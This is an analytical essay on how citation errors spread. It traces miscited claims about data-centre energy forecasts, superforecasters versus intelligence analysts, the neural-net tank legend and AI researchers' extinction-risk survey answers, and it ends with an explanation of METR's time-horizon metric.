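Andrae and Edler's paper is also the best-known example of a forecast that people kept citing despite the evidence against it. It extrapolates energy use from a base year using assumptions about growth in data traffic and improvements in efficiency. Small changes in those assumptions have large effects over time. If traffic grows by 30 percent a year and the energy needed per unit of data falls by 5 percent, energy use is multiplied by 1.30 × 0.95 each year and grows about eightfold in a decade. If the energy per unit falls by 20 percent a year instead, total use rises by only about half.

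Andrae and Edler capped efficiency improvements at 5 percent a year from 2022 because they expected progress in computer chips to slow down. According to Mytton and Ashtine, Andrae and Edler did not explain why they chose 5 percent, and their sources for the slowdown were online magazine articles.

Their highest figure for data center energy use in 2020 was 1,200 TWh. Later studies based on equipment and company data put actual use that year at around 200 TWh, though Mytton also considers a 400 TWh estimate credible. Traffic had grown rapidly, as expected, but servers had become more efficient and much of the work had moved to large cloud facilities that waste less power. During the pandemic, telecom operators such as Telefónica reported a jump in traffic without a matching rise in their networks' energy use.

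The paper was still widely cited. It had nearly 600 citations by about 2021, according to Mytton, who considers it the most commonly cited source for extreme claims about data center energy. Some of those citations come from critics, and nobody seems to have counted how many authors accept its numbers.

Mytton and Ashtine trace one way the assumption that energy use rises with data traffic reached the public. It appears in a 2013 paper by Corcoran and Andrae, whose scenarios were adapted by Andrae and Edler in 2015. The Shift Project, a French think tank, based the method of a 2019 report on Andrae and Edler's, and many news outlets cited that report. By 2019 several studies had found that energy use was not following traffic. The Shift Project cited only one of them, the 2016 report by Shehabi and colleagues, as evidence that energy use was likely to grow. That report projected growth of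 only 4 percent between 2014 and 2020, so the citation is literally defensible but misleads readers about what the report found.

Most uses of Andrae and Edler's forecast have a different problem. The source fully supports the sentence "A 2015 study projected that data centers could use up to 1,200 TWh in 2020," so a checker who compares only the two should pass it, even if a writer uses it to argue that data centers consume far more power than they do. Catching that error requires knowing how much power data centers went on to use.

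A newer review, *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), graded the quality of more than 100 publications from 2014 onward. All the studies it graded "low" were extrapolations of this type, and they put global data center energy use in 2023 at 480 to 2,000 TWh. The studies with higher grades put it at 190 to 560 TWh.

These grades are partly circular, because the reviewers judged quality subjectively and the modeling method was one of their criteria. But the reviewers also added up energy data from 60 of the largest data center operators and scaled the total to the whole market. This gave 300 to 380 TWh for 2023, which is lower than every low-graded estimate.

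AI has since made rapid growth in data center energy use more plausible, but Andrae and Edler's highest projection for 2030 still looks far too high. Kamiya and Coroamă consider it plausible that AI will use 200 to 400 TWh in data centers that year, and expect this to be 35 to 50 percent of all data center energy use. That implies a total of roughly 600 to 800 TWh, about a tenth of Andrae and Edler's highest figure. Kamiya and Coroamă advise energy modelers not to project more than five years ahead, and journalists not to pick out the most extreme scenarios.

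### An estimate for the field

A reasonable guess is that about one in ten citations in writing on AI risk and technology forecasts has a serious error. This is between the 8 percent found in medical journals and the 15 percent flagged on Longterm Wiki. It is closer to the medical figure because people judged those citations and the wiki's checker is untested.

Even in medicine, where dozens of audits exist, the prediction interval for serious errors runs from 2 to 26 percent. AI risk writing has no audits, so there is little basis for a narrower range. Its true average could be 4 percent or 20 percent given what is known so far, and the rate probably differs between a government-backed report with dozens of reviewers and a quickly written blog post.

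Checking as few as 200 randomly chosen claim-source pairs would narrow this range a lot. If 20 of them had serious errors, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 15 percent. The pairs would have to come from texts by many different authors, because a sample from only a few would mostly measure those authors' error rates.

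## How an error spreads from one text to the next

Many miscitations are copies of earlier ones, although an error rate counts each as a separate mistake. An author finds a claim with a reference attached and reuses both without opening the source. One misreading can reach dozens of texts this way. It also looks more credible as it spreads, because readers assume that each author who repeats it has checked the source.

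### Copying from other reference lists

A correct reference looks the same whether its author read the source or copied the details from another paper, but a misprint can be evidence of copying. If two papers give the same wrong page number for a source, one author probably copied it from the other, or both copied it from a third paper.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, used repeated misprints to estimate how many authors copy their references. Of about 4,300 citations to a 1973 physics paper, 196 had a misprint. These included only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

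The simplest estimate assumes that the first author to make each misprint was working from the original paper. On that assumption, 45 of the 196 authors whose citations were misprinted, or 23 percent, consulted the original, and the other 151 copied someone else's misprint. But some of the 45 probably made their error while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) also note in *Theory of citing* that misprinted citations are an unrepresentative sample. Copying multiplies misprints, so copied citations are more common among misprinted citations than among citations in general.

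Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore modeled how misprints spread:

1. A new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original.
2. With probability *R*, the author takes the details from the original. Otherwise the author copies them from the citing paper.
3. In either case, the author introduces a new misprint with a small probability *M*.

Let *N* be the number of citations, *T* the number with a misprint, and *D* the number of different misprints. In the long run, the model gives *R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*), which is 22 percent for the 1973 paper. Dropping the assumption that the pattern of misprints has had time to settle lowers the estimate to 17 percent.

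A fuller study, Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), covered twelve well-known physics papers. In simulations, estimates of *R* for individual papers ranged from 10 to 49 percent, but all twelve were consistent with a common value of about 20 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that authors copy about 70 to 90 percent of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

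Simkin and Roychowdhury also tested some of their critics' objections. One was that authors may repeat their own misprints in later papers, which would look like copying from others. Correcting for this raised the simple estimate for the 1973 paper from 23 to 29 percent. The citation database had also introduced some misprints. Of the 88 misprinted citations they looked up, 16 were correct in the published article.

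Two writers might also make the same misprint by chance. The 2002 paper dismissed this possibility with a faulty calculation, which put the number of ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong at 10,000. There are only 36, since each of the four digits has nine wrong values. The conclusion still holds, because if a particular misprint made up one in 50 of all independent misprints, it should have appeared about four times among the 196, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

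The evidence that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper is weaker. In 2002 Simkin and Roychowdhury wrote that only about 20 percent of citers read the original, and a discussion on the technology site Slashdot was titled "Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite". But they counted anyone who took the details from a trusted database as a reader, and anyone who read the paper but copied the reference for convenience as a non-reader. In the fuller study they concede that they can't rigorously prove that copiers haven't read the paper.

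The 20 percent figure is also specific to famous papers. Authors are more likely to find a little-cited paper directly, so the model gives a higher share of readers for ordinary papers, about 33 percent on average for the journal *Physical Review D*.

Authors copy content the same way they copy page numbers, and this can do more harm. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke, who traced quotations of a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. Cole and Cole had quoted it with three distortions in their research on science. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. According to Hoerman and Nowicke, even the meaning of the passage changed.

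### Selective citation and hypotheses that become facts

A false impression can spread even if every citation is accurate. Suppose ten studies test a claim, and only four support it. If an author cites just those four, a checker who compares each citation with its source, one at a time, will pass them all.

*Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* examined citations in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Authors were 1.5 times as likely to cite a publication that found harm as one that found none.

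The best-known study of how such choices add up is Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, published in the medical journal BMJ in 2009. Greenberg mapped the literature on the belief that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations.

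Greenberg found three kinds of distortion. In citation bias, authors leave out papers that weaken or refute the belief. In amplification, papers with no data on the question repeat the belief and cite other papers for it, so the number of papers supporting it grows while the number of experiments stays the same. Invention, the third kind, includes presenting a hypothesis as fact through citation alone.

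Small changes in wording can turn a hypothesis into a stated fact. In an invented example, one author writes that a protein may damage muscle. A second writes that the first "proposed that the protein damages muscle". A third, who hasn't read the first text, cites the second for the statement that the protein damages muscle.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of an operation to remove tumors that have spread to the lungs, reports the same pattern. Its citation network contains 72 studies, most of which followed patients who had the operation. These studies cite one another heavily, but only two cite an article by Åberg and colleagues that questioned whether the operation works. The reviewers openly criticize the operation. A low citation count also doesn't prove bias, because researchers can have good reasons not to cite a paper.

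Networks like these take a lot of work to build because an ordinary reference points to a whole paper, so someone has to read the text to find out which claim it is meant to support. *Micropublications* proposes a data format in which authors would cite individual claims, so readers could trace a claim back to the underlying data and methods.

### A test of the telephone effect

*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) tested whether scientific findings change as they pass from one text to the next, like a whispered message in the children's game of telephone.

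One study searched the full text of about 42 million papers for sentences that report a finding and end with a single reference. In each cited paper, software picked out the sentences that state results or conclusions. A model trained on human ratings then scored how well each of these matched the citing sentence, from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (the same information). The highest score became the citation's fidelity score. This produced about 13 million pairs of citing and cited sentences, with most scores around 3.5.

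In one low-scoring pair, rated 2.8, the citing sentence says that brain scans vary within the same person because of factors such as diet and time of day. The closest sentence in the cited paper says that studies use different scanners and methods.

Fidelity was higher when authors cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field, or papers that are free to read. It was lower when the first author was more senior and when the cited paper was already heavily cited. These effects are small. Citing within one's own field raises the score by 0.03 points, and each decade between the two papers lowers it by 0.07. The differences between fields are larger, with biology and medicine scoring over 0.2 points higher than physics. Together, these factors explain only about 5 percent of the variation in scores, so they help little in guessing which citations in a text are wrong.

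To test the telephone effect, Chen and colleagues compared about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original, but only one also cited an intermediary, a paper that itself cites the original. Fidelity to the original was 0.06 points lower on a five-point scale in the papers that also cited an intermediary. The standard deviation of the scores in the main analysis was only about 0.26, so the difference is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

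Later papers also had lower fidelity to the original when the intermediary they cited had low fidelity to it. One would expect this if later authors reuse an intermediary's wording. But some findings are hard to put in one sentence, which would lower the scores of both the intermediary and the later paper. Citing an intermediary also doesn't prove that the later authors relied on it.

A low score isn't necessarily an error either, since a correct generalization can score lower than a close paraphrase. Chen and colleagues caution that their scores do not directly measure miscitation. The study is decent evidence that findings change more when authors also cite an intermediary, but it doesn't show how many errors are passed on. A claim can also go wrong without an intermediary, because the first writer to repeat it can leave out its conditions.

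### "Superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent"

Several of these mechanisms work together in the popular claim that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, were 30 percent more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The research consultancy Arb traced the claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 forum post by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb. The post attributes serious interest in superforecasting to reports that skilled generalists beat experts. The same comparison matters for AI, where the question is whether to trust general forecasters or machine-learning researchers.

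The claim goes back to forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the top 2 percent superforecasters. Intelligence analysts had their own prediction market, where participants trade on the outcomes of events and the prices serve as probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, describe it as a market with play-money points. The commentary *Too soon to tell* points out that the analysts in this market chose to take part and were a small subset of all US analysts.

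#### What the study compared

The usual source for the claim is an unpublished 2015 paper by the IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. They compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. They measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

The analysts' market had an error score of about 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's most accurate method, an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, scored about 0.15, which is 34.7 percent lower. People usually describe this as "34.7 percent more accurate".

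All Surveys Logit combines recent forecasts from many people, giving more weight to those with a good record, relevant expertise and a favorable psychological profile. It then pushes the result toward 0 or 100 percent, because each forecaster has only part of the available information and is therefore more cautious than the whole group should be. A weighted average of 70 percent might become 85 percent. The forecasts came from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters.

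Two other results from the same paper rarely appear in retellings. The project's prediction market for ordinary forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market, and the simple average of the forecasters' predictions did notably worse than the analysts.

These results suggest that much of the 34.7 percent came from the algorithm and not from better forecasters. Nobody seems to have applied the algorithm to the analysts' own forecasts, which would be the obvious test. Other factors might also have contributed. For example, the project's forecasters received gift cards for taking part, and analysts may trust information too much because it is secret. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the algorithm after seeing which method had done best. That can exaggerate an advantage, though they reported that several other methods were within 2 percent of the one they picked.

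#### How the claim changed

The 30 percent figure is older than the paper. On November 1, 2013, the columnist David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post that the top forecasters had beaten the average for analysts with access to secret data by about 30 percent. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, so the column can't be based on the full results that Goldstein and colleagues later reported. Christian Ruhl, a researcher who commented on Arb's post, wrote that someone had leaked results from the program to Ignatius. Those results may have come from an earlier year of the tournament.

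*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) then merged the two sources, stating that in the study by Goldstein and colleagues, "superforecasters outperformed U.S. intelligence analysts" by roughly 30 percent when both groups answered the same questions. This wording substitutes "superforecasters" for an algorithm that pooled thousands of people's forecasts, and "analysts" for a prediction market.

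The error was unusually persuasive because Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, had led the Good Judgment Project. It may have arisen because two different margins were both about 30 percent. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement, apparently by Tetlock, that the project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30 percent. It adds that superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market by about the same margin. Someone who remembered only the number could easily attach it to the wrong comparison.

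Later texts repeated the claim, including Wikipedia and a paper from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, by Karvetski (2021), *Superforecasters*. The wording varied from text to text:

| Text | Who did better | Compared with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatius, 2013 | "The top forecasters" | Average for analysts with secret data | About 30% |
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2015 | Best algorithm, pooling thousands of forecasters | Prediction market of analysts | 34.7% |
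| Mellers and colleagues, 2017 | Superforecasters | US intelligence analysts | Roughly 30% |
| Karvetski, 2021 | Superforecasters | US intelligence analysts with classified information | Over 30% |
| Wikipedia, as quoted in 2022 | Top forecasters in the project | Intelligence officers with classified information | "Reportedly 30%" |

A checker who compared only the figures would find little wrong, because the number barely changes and the errors are in the nouns. A popular version, which Arb's post quoted as "Supers are 30% better than the CIA", went further by naming the CIA, which is only one of the agencies in the intelligence community.

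#### How Arb's audit repeated part of the error

Arb's post called the 30 percent claim a common misconception and explained that the algorithm accounted for part of the gap. But in the first version, the auditors kept an error about the other side of the comparison, stating that Goldstein and colleagues had shown that superforecasters outperformed the intelligence community.

A reader, Tim Oliver, objected the next day that the algorithm had used forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants. Misha Yagudin of Arb replied by quoting the 2017 paper and argued that its authors were the better authority on what counted as superforecasting. Oliver then confirmed his objection using the project's public data and asked whether Arb had contacted Good Judgment.

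Arb then emailed Good Judgment and changed "superforecasters" to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". On March 14, eight days after the post appeared, Yagudin reported that Good Judgment had confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Yagudin agreed that the citations were misleading and said that Arb knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market.

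Arb's mistake was reasonable. Few people would expect the leaders of a project to misdescribe a study of it. The auditors also had the original paper, but they read it in light of the later summary and so thought its description of a mixed pool referred to superforecasters. Settling Oliver's question required either the data or someone who had worked on the project.

#### Good Judgment's account

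Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then published their own account. They accept that imprecise language on the company's website added to the confusion. They write that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Nobody could compare superforecasters and analysts on the same kind of platform either, because the project had no prediction market for superforecasters until the following year.

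The comparison between the superforecasters and the analysts is indirect. All Surveys Logit beat the analysts' market one year, and the next year it showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from the superforecasters' market. The superforecasters might therefore have beaten the analysts' market too. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the two comparisons used different questions, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good.

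They write that "Superforecasting methods" produced forecasts 34.7 percent more accurate than those from the analysts' market. This is defensible if the phrase means the company's methods in general, but a hurried reader could easily misread it as the original, mistaken claim.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) are more careful. They refer to "an algorithm for analyzing prediction polls" and report that both this algorithm and the analysts' market often proved more accurate than traditional intelligence analysis. So the analysts' market, which no longer operates, was an improvement on the usual methods, even though it lost in the popular version of the story.

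### A story with no source

The superforecaster claim leads back to a real study, but other citation chains end with a text that cites nothing or one that doesn't contain the claim. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) searched for such endings behind two sets of claims about irrigation, one about food and the other about water, in citation networks of 764 and 2,926 documents.

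In AI, a story about detecting tanks has spread through a famous chain of this kind. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It worked perfectly on the researchers' photographs but failed on new ones. Someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Writers use the story to warn that an AI system can learn something other than what its designers intended.

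Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, searched for the origin of the tank story and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it never happened as usually told. Branwen collected versions going back to the early 1990s, and they disagree on almost every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The network has to tell tanks from trees, American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. In some versions the tanks appear on sunny days rather than cloudy ones, and in others the network relies on the time of day or how a lab developed the film.

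Some authors repeated the story with caveats, while others presented it as fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, told it in 2008 but added that it might not be true and that he had never found an original source. A computer science textbook from 2003 stated that the US military had carried out such a project.

When authors cite a source for the story, the chain of citations usually ends with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the neural network approach to AI). Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year has an almost identical passage but omits the words "the legend of", so someone who read only the book would have had no reason to doubt the story.

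Branwen found two possible origins in the 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk about a network that detected tanks in photographs. He suggested there that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he never said that anyone had confirmed this.

At about the same time, Laveen Kanal and a colleague, Randall, were developing software to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the software worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness, which would have prevented the failure in the story.

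According to Branwen's reconstruction, Fredkin heard a talk about Kanal and Randall's work and asked about brightness. People in the audience repeated the question, and over time people came to repeat it as a finding. The results that would have contradicted it were secret, so the researchers couldn't publish them. Storytellers then added a failed test and a cause for the difference in brightness, and Dreyfus put one version into print.

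This account fits the evidence, but much of it is a guess. No document shows that Fredkin's meeting concerned Kanal and Randall's project, and a search that finds nothing can't rule out a forgotten failure elsewhere. The case against the story is still strong, because people have looked for a source for years and a real project would probably have left some trace in half a century.

Branwen advises authors to cite real examples of the problem instead, but these also need checking. One popular example is a network that told wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues described it in 2016, but they had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. By 2017, an article was presenting it as an accidental failure.

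## How survey results and measurements lose their conditions when cited

The network that told wolves from dogs by the snow became a false example because a writer left out that its makers had deliberately trained it badly. Survey results and measurements go wrong in the same way when a writer cites a number without saying who answered, exactly what they were asked, or what the number measures. This has happened to two of the most cited figures in arguments about AI, a survey result on human extinction and a measurement of how long a task AI models can complete.

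### What AI Impacts asked

In 2023, many people repeated the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses (a 17 percent response rate), some of them incomplete. To keep the survey short, it gave each participant a random selection of the questions.

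Three of the questions dealt with extinction or something close to it:

- **Long-run outcome:** Participants had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5 percent.
- **Any AI advances:** Participants gave the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5 percent.
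- **Loss of control:** Participants gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. The median was 10 percent.

The group first asked the long-run question in its 2016 survey. Grace writes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that she added the other two questions because "extremely bad" seemed ambiguous in retrospect.

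The answers to the two new questions are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. AI Impacts suggests that the inconsistency may be noise, since different random groups answered the two questions. People may also find a more specific story easier to believe. Grace adds that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent, so a few different answers could have moved it from one figure to the other.

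The "half" in the popular claim appears to come from the loss-of-control question, which received 162 answers, 81 of them 10 percent or higher. With a sample of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from about 42 to 58 percent, even if the people who responded were typical.

### How it became "half of AI researchers"

One influential version came from Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology. The center's episode page for *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a talk by Harris and Aza Raskin, lists as its first takeaway that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI".

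Harris's version keeps the part about control but changes the outcome. Someone who expects humanity to survive under permanent AI rule could have answered 10 percent in the survey and 0 percent to Harris's version. AI Impacts itself considers this a real weakness of the results. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and nobody knows how much of their probability was for literal extinction.

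A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark went further in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), an essay for Time magazine. He wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 percent chance of "causing human extinction", and linked to the survey page. Later in the essay, he called them "half of all AI researchers". He compared them to astronomers who give an incoming asteroid a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Unlike astronomers, who can calculate an asteroid's orbit, the survey's participants were guessing about technology that didn't exist yet.

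Tegmark's sentence doesn't mention control, so its wording is closest to the question about any AI advances. At least half of those who answered it gave 5 percent or less. He may instead have used AI Impacts' summary at the top of the linked page, which reports that 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. In that case he dropped the assumption that machines will surpass human workers and treated an example of a bad outcome as the outcome itself. A checker can't tell which result he meant, because the linked page contains all three.

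*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much closer to the source. It gives the 48 percent figure, attributes it to "respondents" and quotes the survey's description of the outcome. It makes two small errors. It describes the participants as people who attended the conferences, but AI Impacts had selected people who published there. It also gives their number as 738, but 559 people answered this question.

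### The "4 percent" response rate

In May 2023 the journalist Mathias Sundin published a rebuttal on Warp News, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. He argued that the claim rested on a question that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted had answered, a response rate of 4 percent.

The division is correct, but it uses the wrong denominator. AI Impacts put the loss-of-control question to only some of the participants, chosen at random, so the rest did not skip it. AI Impacts had explained this in the first version of its survey page, dated August 3, 2022, nine months before Sundin's article. It wrote that participants received "randomized subsets" of the questions, and that different random subsets received the two extinction questions.

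AI Impacts doesn't state how many people saw the loss-of-control question in 2022, but the question's response rate was probably between 13 and 17 percent, at least three times Sundin's figure. The upper estimate is the response rate for the whole survey, which applies if everyone who received the question answered it. The lower estimate comes from the long-run question, which went to all participants in the 2023 survey. If it also went to everyone in 2022, its 559 answers mean that about a quarter of respondents didn't answer it, so its response rate was 13 percent.

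Sundin also omits the result that most weakens his rebuttal. He calls the long-run question a better guide because more people answered it, and he lists its medians and means. But he doesn't mention that 48 percent of its respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is almost the same as the figure he is trying to debunk.

His summary also omits a condition. He writes that twice as many respondents believed in a good outcome as in a bad one, but he is counting the 110 people who gave an *extremely* good outcome a chance of 50 percent or more and the 50 who gave an extremely bad one the same chance. Together they make up less than a third of those who answered.

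Some of Sundin's criticism holds up. Authors at two machine-learning conferences are not a representative sample of all AI researchers. He also notes that the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote of "over 700 top academics" in The New York Times, although far fewer people had answered the question. These points show that the source doesn't fully support the popular claim, but not that the claim is false, as the rebuttal's headline says.

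Sundin ends by recommending that writers use AI to check their facts. His example is a warning from ChatGPT that it couldn't find a report he had cited. The warning was a false alarm, since according to his footnote the report existed but was too recent for ChatGPT's training data.

### Who chose to answer

Even with a 17 percent response rate, the results could be biased, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*. Most of her evidence comes from the 2023 survey, which had a 15 percent response rate.

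The invitation to that survey described its topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known it would cover extinction. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95 percent reached the end, and on average 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues did have a response rate of 4 percent.

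Her best evidence is a comparison within the sample. AI Impacts asked participants how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. If the median stays the same without people who have a special interest in AI risk, they can't be the reason for it.

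This does less to rule out the opposite problem, that skeptics stayed away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports, for example, that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk.

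Suppose everyone who looked at the questions and left would have given a probability below 10 percent. The highest share of respondents giving at least 10 percent in the 2023 survey would then fall from 51 percent to about 43 percent. That is still a lot of worried researchers, but this rough calculation leaves out everyone who never opened the survey.

The reassuring figures may also apply better to 2023 than to 2022. In 2023, 97 percent of respondents answered the long-run question, compared with 76 percent in 2022. If AI Impacts gave the question to everyone in both years, many more people dropped out of the 2022 survey, which is the source of the popular claim.

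Dietterich also objected that participants had to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. This is a fair criticism of the long-run question, but the questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and they got similar or higher answers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others objected to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned about AI risk, and to the absence of AI ethics conferences.

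These are reasons to give the survey less weight, but they don't show that anyone misquoted it. The Scientific American headline is stronger than the article, which reports that some researchers think the survey may have been biased.

### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report results from 2,778 respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They added a version of the extinction question with a 100-year time limit.

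| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Gave 10% or more, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | Not reported | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
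| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The loss-of-control result held up in a sample four times as large, so "half of respondents" is a fair summary of that question. But a writer who cites only that figure is citing the highest of four, and the range of 38 to 51 percent is more informative.

Even a writer who copies from the paper can introduce an error here. Grace and colleagues write in the abstract that these respondents gave "at least" a 10 percent chance, but in the results section they write "greater than". The difference matters because many people answer with round numbers such as 10. The abstract must be right, because if 51 percent had given more than 10 percent on the loss-of-control question, the median would have been above 10 percent, and it was not.

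A mean can also mislead when it is cited without the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, reports that researchers estimated "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", citing Wikipedia. It keeps the time limit but omits that the estimate also covered disempowerment and that the median was 5 percent. The mean is almost three times the median because some respondents gave very high probabilities, so a reader who sees only the mean will probably overestimate how worried the typical respondent was.

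*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows that a full citation can be short. When citing another survey, it gives the exact question on AI advances, the median of 5 percent, the mean of 16.2 percent and the number of answers, 1,321. The paper itself surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, and their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. Before comparing the two groups, it lists reasons their answers might differ, including a self-selected audience and a change to the question's wording.

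The same survey is often cited for predictions of when AI will match humans, and these depend even more on the question. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two events sound nearly identical, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts are 69 years apart. Someone can argue that human-level AI is either near or far away by citing only one of these dates. The forecast for tasks also assumes that scientific activity continues without major disruption, which would not hold in a big war or under a long ban on AI research.

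### Other surveys of experts

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Grace described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but AI Impacts had not published them on its blog by mid-April 2026.

Grace and colleagues summarize several other surveys, which differ in who took part, what outcome they covered and over what period. In a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences as in the 2022 survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

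The answer format can also affect people's estimates. Karger and colleagues showed one group examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that this explains the AI Impacts results, since someone who means 0.0001 percent would probably enter 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that nobody seems to have repeated the finding.

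Newer surveys will be easy to confuse with the old claim. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if business continued as usual. But "catastrophic" includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could favor that policy while giving extinction a very low probability.

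### METR's time horizon

The second figure comes from METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models. In 2025 it introduced the "time horizon", which expresses a model's ability as a length of time. METR arrives at it in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals complete a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks it estimates the time.
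2. The AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

The curve has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

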